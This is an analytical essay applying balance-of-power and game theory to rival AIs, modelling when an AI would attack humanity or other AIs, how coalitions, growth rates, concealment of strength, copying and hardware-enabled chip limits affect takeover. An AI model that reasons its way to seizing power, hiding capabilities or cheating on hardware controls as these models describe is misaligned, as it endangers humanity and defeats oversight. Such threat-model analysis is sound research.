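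Some defences weaken deterrence. In the example, a missile shield that stopped three quarters of all retaliation would cut the attacker's chance of suffering it from 80% to 20%, making the attack worthwhile again. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* cites anti-ballistic missiles as a destabilising defence, and argues that technologies have no built-in balance between offence and defence because their effects depend largely on how rivals behave. That seems right for a missile shield, but a better lock on a data centre protects its owner without helping it survive retaliation from a rival it has attacked.

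If two AIs care only about their shares of power, the threat of retaliation may not deter either from attacking. With three such AIs it could, because an attacker that suffered heavy losses would lose share to the third.

### Would AIs attack before any balance forms?

A more pessimistic view is that AIs with incompatible goals would fight long before they could settle into a balance. In a simple model of this view, an AI must first defeat humanity and then every other AI. Its chance of defeating humanity grows each year, but so does the number of AIs. If all of them are equally likely to win the final war, its overall chance is

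chance of defeating humanity / number of AIs.

Suppose an AI has a 1% chance against humanity today and has no rivals yet. If that chance doubles every year while the number of AIs grows by half, its overall chance is about 5.6% after six years, so it should wait. If that chance instead grows by half every year while the number of AIs doubles, its overall chance falls to 0.75% after one year and about 0.18% after six. It should then attack immediately, even though it is almost certain to fail. The decision would be the same if the AI started with a one-in-a-million chance, since only the growth rates matter. An AI that improves slowly is therefore the most likely to attack early. The number of AIs might also grow quickly, because a new version of the same software with a slightly different goal counts as another rival.

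The advice to attack early depends heavily on assuming that peace is worth nothing. Let victory be worth 100 and failure 0, as before. An attack with a 1% chance of success is then worth 1, so an AI should attack only if it expects less than 1 from living alongside the others. That is plausible for an AI that is about to be replaced, but less plausible for one that controls a fifth of the world's resources.

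The model also assumes that the number of comparable rivals keeps rising, which it doesn't in an oligopoly. If the number is fixed at five, and the chance of winning against humanity starts at 1% and doubles every year, an AI's overall chance of winning rises from 0.2% to 12.8% in six years, so waiting is now the better choice under the same equation. New AIs might still appear, but building one that could challenge the leaders may take a huge data centre, and the resources needed for arming limit how many can survive.

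AIs that are willing to delay a fight with humanity could still fight each other first. In a second part of the pessimistic argument, two AIs have these payoffs, with A's listed first.

| | B attacks first | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks first | 20, 20 | 51, 10 |
| A waits | 10, 51 | 50, 50 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack. But if B waits, A gains only one point by attacking, for a payoff of 51 instead of 50. A threat of retaliation that cost the attacker two points would lower the 51 to 49 and make mutual waiting a Nash equilibrium alongside mutual attack. If a first strike were worth 90, both would still attack despite a two-point threat.

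## Can weaker AIs survive by joining against the strongest?

Millidge expects an AI oligopoly to last, mainly because weaker AIs can combine against a leader. An AI with more resources can use them to acquire still more, so a small early lead might widen until its holder could overwhelm everyone else. Strategy video games such as *Civilization* reward expansion in the same way, and a human who pulls ahead of the computer-controlled players usually wins. When all the players are human, though, the others see the threat and combine against the leader. Millidge observes that the shifting alliances in such games usually settle into two blocs of almost equal strength.

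He thinks AIs could keep up a similar stalemate indefinitely, even through random shocks, unless they grow extremely fast. He admits that coalitions contain leaders better in games than they did in history. Players can talk instantly and mostly care about winning, whereas the rulers of past empires communicated slowly and wanted many other things. AIs might be more like the players in both respects.

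But a coalition that stops the strongest AI doesn't necessarily protect the weakest. In the 1980s, political scientists worked out which states a balance of power would protect, and their results apply to any rivals that meet the same assumptions.

### Threats and counterthreats

Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, looked for the exact conditions under which no state has to fear for its existence. With rival AIs in place of states, their main assumptions are these:

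- Each rival holds some amount of a single resource, which it can divide and hand over in any quantity.
- Resources measure strength. A coalition with more than half of the total can take anything it wants from the others, at no cost to itself.
- Each rival wants as many resources as possible, but its own survival comes first.
- Every rival knows what the others hold, and considers what each move would lead to later.

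Together, these assumptions imply that no rival will help another get more than half of all resources, because a rival with a majority could eliminate everyone else, including those who helped it.

A threat is a proposal by a coalition with a majority to take resources from the others and divide them in a particular way. A counterthreat is a victim's alternative proposal that some of the attackers prefer, so the original coalition breaks up.

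In one of Niou and Ordeshook's examples, five rivals, A, B, C, D and E, hold 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40 units respectively. The total is 300, so a coalition needs more than 150 to win. If A, B and C threaten to eliminate E and divide its 40 units, with 20 going to A and 10 each to B and C, E can respond by immediately giving 30 units to A. A then has 150, more than the 140 it would have after the attack, and E keeps 10.

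Nobody can now improve on this division. The other four hold 150 units between them, so neither side can defeat the other. None of the four will help A gain more, because even one extra unit would give it a majority. If B wants E's last 10 units, it needs A's help, since B, C and D have only 140 units together. But B can't let A take any of E's units, and A has no reason to join an attack that brings it nothing. E is therefore safe, although it has lost three quarters of its units.

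E saves itself here by strengthening its strongest rival, A, rather than joining a coalition against it. A is also the only rival that E can bring up to exactly half, since B would need 100 units. So the theory doesn't predict that the weak will always side against the strong. They may help the strongest reach half, but not exceed it.

### Which rivals survive?

Niou and Ordeshook's first theorem is that every rival survives exactly when every rival is essential. A rival is essential if it belongs to at least one minimal winning coalition, which is a group that holds more than half of all resources but would lose its majority if any member left. In the example, A and E form such a group with 160 units. B, C, D and E form another with 180, because losing even a member with 40 would leave them with 140. Every rival belongs to at least one of these groups, so all five are essential.

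A rival is essential if some group would win with it and lose without it, and this lets it bargain for its survival. A rival that isn't essential has nothing comparable to offer. Suppose four rivals hold 110, 100, 80 and 10 units. Any two of the first three already have a majority, and the last can't give anyone a majority by joining. It also can't protect itself by giving its 10 units to the strongest, because that would bring the strongest only to 120, short of half the total. The other three can divide its resources and end up with, for example, 115, 103 and 82. All three are essential, so the eliminations stop there.

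The same 10 units would be enough if the others had different amounts. With holdings of 145, 75, 70 and 10, the weakest rival can reach 155 by joining either the strongest or the middle two, which have only 145 without it. The weakest rival is therefore safer here, where the leader has nearly half of the total, than it was when the leader had 110.

This theorem relies on a strict assumption about what a protector wants. In the case of 110, 100, 80 and 10, the second and third rivals have 180 units together and could defend the weakest without its help. They might do so just to stop the strongest from growing. If rivals defend one another for that reason, some inessential rivals could survive too.

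According to the second theorem, the division of resources stays fixed only when one rival has exactly half. If the largest rival has less than half, some coalition can threaten the others and force a change, as happened to E. If it has more than half, it can take everything. Van Belle (1998), in *Balance of Power and System Stability*, calls a system with resource stability "frozen". Every rival in a frozen system also survives, because its share doesn't change.

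Fixed divisions of resources are similarly rare in *Asymmetric majority pillage games* (Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara, 2023), which models a world where powerful groups can seize resources from weaker ones. With three agents, at most six of the infinitely many possible divisions are safe from every coalition.

The table applies both theorems to several ways of dividing 300 units.

| Resources | Which rivals survive? | Do the shares stay fixed? |
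|---|---|---|
| 151, 149 | Only the larger | No |
| 150, 150 | Both | Yes |
| 120, 100, 80 | All three | No |
| 149, 149, 2 | All three | No |
| 150, 100, 50 | All three | Yes |
| 110, 100, 80, 10 | The first three | No |
| 145, 75, 70, 10 | All four | No |
| 120, 50, 50, 40, 40 | All five | No |

Two rivals are safe only at exact parity. If one is even slightly larger, it has a majority by itself and doesn't need the other. Three rivals are safe whenever each has less than half, because any two then have a majority together but neither has one alone. Every pair is therefore a minimal winning coalition, and a rival with 2 units out of 300 can be as essential as the two with 149 each. If one rival has exactly half, all three still survive and the shares stop changing.

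System stability without resource stability matches the earlier reading of "semi-stable", but the original model doesn't explain why the shares would keep changing. They stop changing once a threatened rival has given the leader enough resources to bring it up to half of the total. For a world to stay semi-stable for a long time, something else must disturb the balance, such as unequal growth, which Niou and Ordeshook added later. A disturbance is dangerous when the leader has exactly half, because even the smallest gain would give it control.

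### Allies that cannot trust each other

Allies might not carry out the threats and counterthreats they propose, so Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, modelled the moves themselves. In his game, each player sees what the others have already done and nobody can enforce a promise. He found that systems of two, three, four or five states can all be stable even when one state can gain only at another's expense. He concluded that this conflict of interest makes them more stable.

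Suppose three AIs, A, B and C, have 40, 35 and 25 per cent of all resources, and A and B attack C. C directs its defence against B, which leaves A free to take C's resources. Once A has taken 10 percentage points, it has half of all resources, and with any more it could beat B and C together. B can't make A stop at an agreed share, so it has to turn against A before A gets that far. C ends up weaker but survives because its enemies can't trust each other.

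Wagner notes that how much the victim keeps depends on how quickly an unopposed attacker can absorb resources and how long the others need to redirect theirs. If A takes 2 points a week and B needs three weeks to redirect its forces, B must start redirecting them by the time A has 44 per cent. If A could take 5 points a week, it would gain 15 in those three weeks, so B couldn't safely join the attack. If A could seize all of C's resources in a day, it would have 65 per cent before B could respond. Coalitions can't prevent the kind of surprise attack described earlier unless they act faster than the attacker.

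C could also try to save itself by giving A the 10 points. The political scientists Robert Powell and Emerson Niou each pointed out to Wagner that a victim would lose less this way than by fighting. He replied that the gift works only if B has no chance to make a counter-offer before the transfer is complete. Otherwise, B and C would both prefer to combine against A. An AI could perhaps hand over control of computing power in seconds, much faster than a state can give away a province, so B might have no time to make a counter-offer.

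Now suppose A and B could make an agreement that neither could break. A would take 10 points of C's resources and B would take 15, so each would have exactly half. Neither could then defeat the other, and C would be gone. Wagner concluded that binding agreements may make a system less stable, and here they do so by removing the distrust that protected C. He also criticized an earlier theory by the political scientist William Riker for implicitly assuming that coalition members could enforce their agreements.

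*A Model of Balance of Power When N>2* (Khovanskaya, Egorov and Sonin, 2010) describes a large coalition that holds together because any smaller group strong enough to overthrow it would fall apart afterwards. Even a temporary binding agreement can let a smaller group form and destroy the large one. AIs may be able to bind themselves through their software in ways that states cannot, so large coalitions of AIs could be more vulnerable to this than coalitions of states.

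Wagner also found that, in a well-defined sense, the most stable system has three members. The examples in the table suggest one reason. Two rivals need exact parity to survive, and a fourth or fifth may be unnecessary to every coalition, but with three it's enough that nobody has a majority. He found that some distributions lead to peace as well as survival, and that the more stable of these are unequal. For example, with 100 each, any two could attack the third, but with a split of 150, 75 and 75, any coalition that benefited all its members would give the largest rival a majority.

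Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, later built their own model with no outside enforcement. They found at least one such world where a balance of power preserves every state. They compared it to the frictionless planes used to introduce physics, so the result shows that survival is possible but not how common it would be.

### Would an ally gamble on a final fight?

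Distrust of what an ally will do after victory can also protect the third rival. If A and B eliminated C, A would still be stronger than B and could eliminate B next. B should foresee this and refuse to take part. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) summarises an earlier model in which this kind of distrust keeps three rulers together.

They also show that distrust may not prevent an attack when the result of a fight is uncertain. In their own model, three members of an authoritarian regime share the spoils according to their power, and the losing side of any conflict is removed. Two members may attack the third even though both know they will fight each other afterwards.

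The contest function from the previous section can show how this happens. Suppose decisiveness is 2 and the three AIs again have powers of 40, 35 and 25, which don't change after a victory. B receives 35 per cent of the spoils in peacetime. If A and B attack C, their chance of success is

75² / (75² + 25²) = 0.9.

A would then have about a 57% chance of defeating B, which is better than the 53% it would get by sharing with B according to power. So A attacks, and B's chance of winning that second fight is

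35² / (35² + 40²) ≈ 0.43.

B's chance of winning both fights and taking everything is 0.9 × 0.43, or about 0.39. This is more than its peacetime share of 0.35, so B joins the attack if it cares only about its expected share. With a decisiveness of 1, the chance would be exactly 0.35 and B would have nothing to gain.

But B also has a 61% chance of losing everything. The rivals in Niou and Ordeshook's theory put survival first, so they would refuse this gamble. An AI might accept it if it valued every extra unit of resources equally and didn't care about survival for its own sake. The weakest AI's safety may therefore depend on how much its stronger rivals are willing to risk.

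### Can anyone add up the power of AIs?

The examples so far treat power as a single number that adds up across a coalition. Some resources, such as chips, energy and money, work roughly like this, since an AI can give them to another AI and no longer has them afterwards. Skill at planning or a well-protected data centre is harder to transfer, and may be more useful for defence than for helping an ally.

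Geography creates a similar problem for states. In *The geographical imperatives of the balance of power in 3-country systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1987) allowed a country's strength to differ between attack and defence. Only certain countries could then act as the balancer, which shifts the balance of power between the other two, as Britain did in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. By the same reasoning, an AI that is very good at protecting itself might survive without being able to save anyone else. It would count as essential by total resources, but other AIs would gain little from allying with it.

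Poor coordination can also weaken a coalition. If a coalition loses 20% of its combined strength this way, rivals with 180 units can use only 144, which is still enough to beat a leader with 120. But rivals with 155 can use only 124, so they would lose to a leader with 145. With a 20% loss, the leader would need just over 44% of all resources to dominate, instead of just over half. The loss may be smaller if AIs communicate much faster than people, as Millidge expects, but fast communication doesn't give allies the same goals.

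The theory also assumes that everyone knows how strong everyone else is. This matters most when a weak rival gives up resources to stay safe. As *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1997) points out, territory that a state gains today can make it militarily stronger tomorrow. In the first example, E can safely give A 30 units because E knows exactly how many units A will then have. Suppose A has 125 units and is hiding 5 of them. The true total is then 305, and E's transfer brings A to 155, which is a majority.

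A leader has good reason to hide its strength, for example by not releasing its best system, because looking strong invites a coalition against it. A weak AI might instead exaggerate its strength to seem essential.

Copying threatens the balance of power differently from conquest, because an AI can gain capability without taking it from anyone. Suppose A, B and C have 120, 100 and 80 units of power. To get a majority by conquest, A would have to seize more than 30 units, and the others would have time to notice and resist. If A instead secretly copied B's software and gained 70 units, it would have 190, more than the 180 that B and C would still have together.

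Weaker rivals can also benefit from copying. B could give C a copy of its best model, raising C's power from 80 to 100 without losing any power itself, though C might later use the copy against B. But getting stronger doesn't always make a rival safe. In the group of 110, 100, 80 and 10, suppose a stolen model raised the weakest rival from 10 to 60. The total would be 350, and any two of the others would still have a majority without it. It would remain inessential until it reached 70.

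Finally, members of a coalition may leave the fighting to one another. When B, C, D and E oppose A in the five-rival example, they have 180 units against 120. If E stays out, the others still have 140 and can beat A, so E gets the protection without the losses. D can reason the same way, but if both stay out, B and C have only 100 units and A wins. The original theory avoids this problem by assuming that fighting itself causes no losses. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose (1989) later extended it to include them.

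Polborn and Polborn find that two rivals may fight while the third stays out. The third may gain relative strength from this as well as safety. If A, B and C have 120, 100 and 80 units, and A and B each lose 50 in a war, C becomes the strongest, with 80 units against 70 and 50, though all three are still essential. If A and B each lose 80 instead, C has 80 of the remaining 140 units, a majority, and can eliminate them both.

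## What happens when one AI grows faster than the others?

An AI could reach half of all resources by growing faster than its rivals, without taking anything from anyone. Millidge gives two conditions for a small lead to compound into dominance. The first concerns the returns to self-improvement, meaning how much an AI's capability speeds up its next improvement. The second is that the AI's capability must double in much less time than the gap between it and its closest rival.

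To see why the returns matter, suppose a second AI follows exactly the same path as the first, four months behind. An AI that is four times as capable improves twice as fast with diminishing returns, four times as fast with proportional returns, and sixteen times as fast with increasing returns. With proportional returns, capability therefore doubles at regular intervals, here every four months. The table gives the first AI's capability as a multiple of the second's.

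| Returns | Month 8 | Month 12 | Month 20 | Month 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing | 4.00 | 2.25 | 1.56 | 1.47 |
| Proportional | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Increasing | 1.25 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 5.00 |

The second AI catches up in relative terms if returns are diminishing, but the first pulls away if they are increasing. In this example, increasing returns would make the first AI's capability infinite in month 24, so something would have to slow it down before then.

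*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a school of thought in which automated AI research makes any lead grow until nobody can catch up. Proportional returns are not enough to produce this result. If an AI with 200 units and a rival with 100 both grew tenfold, the gap between them would grow from 100 units to 1,000, but the leader would still have two thirds of the total. The balance of power depends on each AI's share, and the leader's share rises only if it has increasing returns or a faster growth rate than its rivals.

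Millidge leans weakly towards diminishing returns, because steady improvement in AI has taken exponentially more computing power and labour. He also thinks the doubling time will be fairly long, since training a new model takes three to six months and building power plants and chip factories takes longer. An AI that could learn new skills without training a successor might improve much faster. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of self-improvement are arguably already visible, because AI coding agents now do a crucial part of AI engineering.

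### How long a lag can the others afford?

With proportional returns, a short formula gives the longest lag at which the followers can still outweigh the leader. Suppose there are N rivals whose resources all double in time d, and that N − 1 equal followers trail the leader by a lag L. When the leader has 2^(t/d) units, each follower has 2^((t − L)/d). The leader has less than half of the total if

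(N − 1) × 2^((t − L)/d) > 2^(t/d).

Dividing both sides by 2^((t − L)/d) leaves N − 1 > 2^(L/d), and therefore

L < d × log₂(N − 1).

| Number of rivals | Lag must be below | If d is 12 months | If d is 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 doubling time | 12 months | 4 months |
| 5 | 2 doubling times | 24 months | 8 months |
| 9 | 3 doubling times | 36 months | 12 months |

With only two rivals, any lag gives the leader a majority of the resources. Having more followers makes a majority harder to reach, but each extra doubling time of lag doubles the number of followers needed to match the leader. Early writers on self-improvement imagined doubling times of seconds to hours. Even if resources doubled only once a day, a leader ten days ahead would have 1,024 times as much as each follower, enough for a majority against 999 of them.

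The formula doesn't depend on time, so a leader that starts below half stays below half as long as nothing else changes. If the median lead of about seven weeks among recent top models were a lag in resources, three AIs would stay in balance as long as resources took more than seven weeks to double. But a lag that is harmless during slow growth can become dangerous when growth speeds up. With three AIs, a lag of four months and a doubling time of 12 months, the leader's share is 39 per cent. If the doubling time falls to three months and the lag stays the same, that share rises to 56 per cent.

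MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect this kind of acceleration once robots can build factories and more robots without human labour. In their example, a $100,000 robot replaces a worker paid $50,000 a year. The robot works nearly around the clock, about five times as many hours as the worker, so its labour is worth $250,000 a year. After $25,000 in annual running costs, it pays for itself in less than six months. If all the profit went into more robots, three AIs could withstand a lag of no more than about half a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse think growth might eventually be faster still, because fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week, but they don't claim that industry will match that rate.

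### When growth rates differ

A leader that grows faster than the others will eventually pass half, however small the difference. Suppose A, B and C have 40, 35 and 25 per cent of all resources. A's resources double every four months, while those of B and C double every five. After t months, A has 40 × 2^(t/4) and the other two together have 60 × 2^(t/5). These are equal when

2^(t/4 − t/5) = 60/40, or t/20 = log₂(1.5) ≈ 0.585,

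which gives t ≈ 11.7 months. Until then, all three are essential and B and C can defeat A together. Afterwards, A can defeat them both. By that time B and C have each grown about fivefold, so an AI that watched only its own growth might not notice the danger.

A small change in the growth rates can move the deadline a lot. A would need about 21 months to reach half if the followers' doubling time were four and a half months instead of five, and less than five months if it were eight. The deadline may also come before A reaches half. If B and C lose 20 per cent of their combined strength through poor coordination, they can no longer beat A after about 5.3 months, when its share reaches 44 per cent.

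AIs with the same technology could still grow at different rates. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, automated factories can copy themselves in two years. If three quarters of them do so while the rest make other goods, the stock grows by 75 per cent every two years. If A ran its factories this way while B and C used only half of theirs for growth, A's share of all factories would rise from 40 to 50 per cent in about 5.3 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that authoritarian countries could overtake democracies by reinvesting more or ignoring environmental rules. Among rival AIs, the advantage would go to whichever put the largest share of its resources into growth.

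### Why the weaker side might attack first

A declining rival has a reason to attack before its position gets worse. Political scientists call such an attack a preventive war. As with surprise attacks, a settlement would spare both sides the damage if they could trust each other to keep it. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) traced preventive war to this commitment problem rather than to unequal growth itself. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both sides would prefer a guarantee that the rising side will not exploit its strength later, but both know the guarantee will be worthless once that side is dominant.

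A numerical example shows how large the shift must be. Suppose A and B divide resources worth 1 in every period, and each values a payoff one period later at 0.9 of its present worth (the discount factor, δ). All the periods together are then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A war destroys a fifth of this and leaves the remaining 8 to the winner. A would win today with probability 0.7, so fighting now is worth 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 to A.

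Next period, and ever after, A's chance of winning will be only 0.3. B can then offer A just enough to stop it fighting, which is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. The most that B can do to keep the peace today is to let A have everything this period. Peace is then worth at most

1 + 0.9 × 2.4 = 3.16

to A, which is much less than 5.6, so A attacks. If its chance were going to fall only to 0.65, peace could be worth 1 + 0.9 × 5.2 = 5.68, slightly more than war, and a deal would be possible.

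In general, let p₁ be A's chance of winning now, p₂ its chance later, and c the fraction that war destroys. A attacks if

(1 − c)(p₁ − δp₂) > 1 − δ.

If A's chance does not fall, this condition cannot hold, even if A is much stronger than B. With the numbers above, A attacks if its chance will fall below about 0.64.

This threshold assumes that B drives the hardest possible bargain later. At the other extreme, B might accept only what it could get by fighting and leave A the rest. If A's chance of winning falls to 0.3, fighting later would be worth 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 to B, so A would receive 4.4. Peace is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 4.4 = 4.96 to A, still less than the 5.6 it expects from war now. War is therefore unavoidable if A's chance will fall below about 0.39. Between 0.39 and 0.64, the outcome depends on how they would bargain. If chances of winning are proportional to resources, and B's resources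 double every four months while A's double every five, A's chance falls from 0.7 to about 0.61 in a year, which is within that range if each period lasts a year.

A promise that B could not break would solve the problem. If B guaranteed A 57 per cent of the resources in every period, A would get 5.7 and B 4.3, and both would do better than by fighting. But B will not want to keep giving A 57 per cent when A would later accept much less.

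*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) finds the same mechanism behind preventive wars, surprise attacks that exploit a first-strike advantage, and fights over things that affect future bargaining power. In each case, a temporarily strong side uses its power to secure a better payoff while it still can. When the shift in power is large and rapid, the other side is certain to want to break its promise.

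An AI that expects to decline is more dangerous if it has long-term goals, because caring about the future makes preventive war more tempting. With a discount factor of 0.99, A will attack a hard-bargaining B even if A's chance of winning will only fall from 0.7 to 0.65. With a discount factor of 0.5, A keeps the peace even when its chance will fall to 0.3, because one period with all the resources is worth so much to it relative to the future. More destructive weapons make war less attractive, but in the original example, with a hard-bargaining B and a fall to 0.3, war is still worthwhile for A unless it destroys more than about 77 per cent of everything.

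### Would a race to superintelligence cause a preventive war?

The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's analysis to states. It argues that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, mainly because of commitment problems.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure. They expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and so see no reason to fight over it. Destroying a rival's AI programme might also be impossible, and the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. But a state that saw its rival's AIs improving themselves very rapidly might risk nuclear war to stop them, as the United States did over missiles in Cuba. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, which adds to the danger there.

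Disbelief would protect rival AIs less from attack, since a strategically capable AI would be unlikely to dismiss another's growth as science fiction. It would still be hard to destroy a rival that had hidden copies or weapons that could survive an attack, and to tell which AI was rising. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and two sides could each believe they had a good chance of winning. They also report the view that espionage could make any lead short-lived. If a declining AI expects to steal its rival's advances within months, it has less reason to attack now.

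In 1987, Niou and Ordeshook added growth to their theory of the balance of power, using a two-period model. A state that invests in growth has less for defence now, so it can become a target before the investment takes effect. Preventive war is one of several possible responses.

Suppose three AIs, A, B and C, have 120, 100 and 80 units, and A invests 70 of its units. It cannot use these for fighting this period, but they will double by the next. A will then have 190 units, more than the 180 that B and C have together, but until then it has only 50 for fighting. B and C could attack immediately with their 180. Alternatively, C could invest 20 of its own units, which would bring B and C to 200 next period and keep A below half of the total. A could also make itself safe by giving 10 of its uninvested units to B. It would then have 180 next period, and the other two would have 190.

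A could also invest too much. If it invested 110 units, it would have only 10 left for fighting, and B's 100 would be enough to defeat A and C together. To grow safely, an AI has to keep enough in reserve that no single rival gains a majority of the available fighting strength.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

The sabotage standoff described earlier, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict in *Superintelligence Strategy*, would be a milder alternative to preventive war. If every state expects its rivals to disable any project that threatens to let one state dominate the others, no state gains by starting one, and the power shift never happens.

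Sabotage could keep the balance by slowing a fast-growing AI without destroying it. In the example with doubling times of four and five months, stopping A's growth for one month in every five would lengthen its average doubling time to five months and cancel its advantage. But A could do the same to its rivals. If every AI lost one month of growth in every five, A would still pass half, after 14.6 months instead of 11.7.

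Critics doubt that the threat would work even between states. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop an AI programme, and find it hard to imagine a state bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres over something that still looked harmless. The critiques they cite include Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. An attack would also be hard to time, because the danger is too uncertain early on to justify one, and a project that is clearly dangerous may already be able to defend itself.

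Rival AIs might be better than states at cyberattacks and quicker to recognise a threat. But any weapon that can reliably stop the leading AI's project could probably disable a weaker AI too, so a world with many such weapons would be more exposed to surprise attack.

### Limits built into the hardware

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes using AI chips to limit power shifts. Each chip would contain a tamper-resistant processor that could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing or block forbidden computations.

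States could use these chips to guarantee one another that none will get too far ahead. The simplest version would cap the computing power or data used in training. This is fairly easy to check, but AIs would still become more capable as algorithms improved, and a state with more chips could use them to find better algorithms faster. A cap on measured capabilities would solve this problem if anyone could design tests that developers could not cheat. States could also agree to share access to their best models, or give each bloc the power to switch off much of the others' computing power. Aarne and Petrie compare this mutual veto to a less explosive form of the sabotage standoff. They expect states to use it mainly to pressure a leader to slow down or share its technology.

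A leader would rather promise only that its AI will not threaten others' sovereignty, for instance by undermining their nuclear weapons, and keep the economic benefits of its lead. Those behind have good reason to refuse, because they may be too weak to demand anything by the time someone invents an unforeseen weapon. This is another example of the commitment problem, and Aarne and Petrie expect those behind to press for limits while they still have leverage.

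The chips could also enforce rules that no single state can change, because updates would need the signatures of all or most members. That comes close to a promise the rising side cannot break, although a state that makes its own chips could gradually leave the agreement. But with three blocs and a majority rule, two blocs could threaten to let the chips' permissions expire unless the third gave in to their demands.

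To test whether members would cheat, Aarne and Petrie use a model with two players. The agreement is worth 1 to each, victory in a race is worth W, and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. Let r be the risk that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and q the cheater's chance of winning if it doesn't. Neither side gains by cheating if

W × (1 − r) × q < 1.

With W at 1.5 and r at 0.1, the agreement holds as long as q is below about 0.74. Aarne and Petrie think inspections could detect cheating early enough to keep q below this. If a flaw let one side unlock huge numbers of chips at once, q would be much higher, because the other side's chips would still be restricted.

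The result depends heavily on W. For an AI that has a third of all resources and values every extra unit equally, winning everything is worth three times as much as its current share. With W at 3 and r still at 0.1, the agreement holds only if q is below 0.37, so a 50% chance of winning would be enough to make the AI cheat. A high risk of catastrophe would restrain it, but r would have to exceed two thirds to rule out cheating at every value of q. Losing control of AI might also be a catastrophe for the human governments in Aarne and Petrie's model but no loss at all to the AIs.

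The same condition determines whether a leader joins the agreement at all. Suppose it has an 80 per cent chance of winning the race if it stays out. With W at 1.5 and r at 0.1, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to it, slightly more than the 1 it would get from the agreement. Weaker members could persuade it to join by offering terms worth 1.1.

### Deals made before the winner is known

A deal should be easier to reach before anyone has a clear lead. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that rivals in this position could prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of everything to a 20 per cent chance of getting it all. An AI that values every unit equally would be indifferent between the two, but even this AI would prefer the deal if a fight would destroy some of the total. If a fifth were lost, the gamble would be worth only 16 per cent of the original total.

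Suppose five AIs with equal chances of winning a fight don't sign a deal, and one of them later has a 60 per cent chance. Fighting is now worth 0.48 to that AI, so it will no longer accept an equal share of one fifth. The other four each have a 10 per cent chance, worth 0.08, so all five could still gain from a deal. But the shares would have to be far less equal, and any AI that expected to become the leader would have an incentive to wait before signing.

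The notes of Amadori and colleagues include an opposite plan by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. He proposed that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that America will decisively win. China would accept rules on safety and non-proliferation, and in return America would share the benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs. China would have no better option by then, so it might well sign. But it would have no way to make America keep its promise. If China foresees this, it has a reason to attack or sabotage the American project earlier, which Aschenbrenner hoped to avoid.

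Signing a deal early does not solve this problem, because the winner must still honour it after winning. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on games about competition to build advanced AI, treats this as a central challenge. It gives the example of China winning the race after promising to let Western states build their own AI systems. It suggests that rivals would have to cooperate on technical measures inside their AI systems to make such promises binding.

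Rivals could also replace one large promise with many small transfers of resources. In the example with doubling times of four and five months, suppose A has reached 45 per cent of all resources. It could stay at 45 per cent by giving B and C about 1.9 per cent of its own resources every month. If it stopped, it would need almost six months to reach half, and B and C could defeat it at any time before then. A therefore has a reason to continue, and B and C lose little if it doesn't. This works only if B and C can see what A has, can act together within those six months, and receive something transferable, such as chips or energy. If A's advantage comes from better algorithms that it keeps secret, giving away chips may not preserve the balance.

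## Can a few AIs cooperate when nobody enforces their agreements?

Rivals that cannot make binding promises can still cooperate if each would lose more from the end of cooperation than it could gain by cheating. In the repeated arming game described at the start, an AI that broke a disarmament deal gained 1 in the first round and lost 1 in every later round. The discount factor δ determines how much those later losses matter. If A arms and both AIs then stay armed forever, A gets 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). If both stay disarmed, A gets 3/(1 − δ), which is at least as much whenever δ is 0.5 or more.

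Game theorists call the general version of this result the folk theorem. It uses a player's minmax payoff, which is the most the player can get when the others try to minimize its payoff. In the arming game an AI's minmax payoff is 2, which it can guarantee by arming. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) showed in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that sufficiently patient players can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each of them more than its minmax payoff, subject to a technical condition when there are more than two players. As *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2025) explains, the key idea is that players can punish a deviator by choosing the action that leaves it worst off.

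The theorem applies to games with no last round. When the players in the earlier example knew which round was the last, they armed from the start. But Fudenberg and Maskin also found that cooperation can survive for most of a long, finite game if the players are slightly unsure what the others want. If B might sincerely prefer peace, A has a reason to keep B's trust until near the end.

### How patient must the rivals be?

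Suppose N AIs share a solar array that produces 1 unit per period. Any AI can seize one period's entire output, but all of them then fight over the array forever and get nothing more from it. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) solves the same problem for firms that keep prices high without an explicit agreement. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market for one period, and a permanent price war then wipes out everyone's profits.

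An AI that keeps to the deal gets 1/N in every period, which is worth 1/(N(1 − δ)) in total. An AI that cheats gets 1 and then nothing. Restraint is therefore worthwhile if

1/(N(1 − δ)) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/N.

Adding rivals makes cheating more tempting, because an AI that cheats has more to take from the others and a smaller share of the gains from future cooperation to lose.

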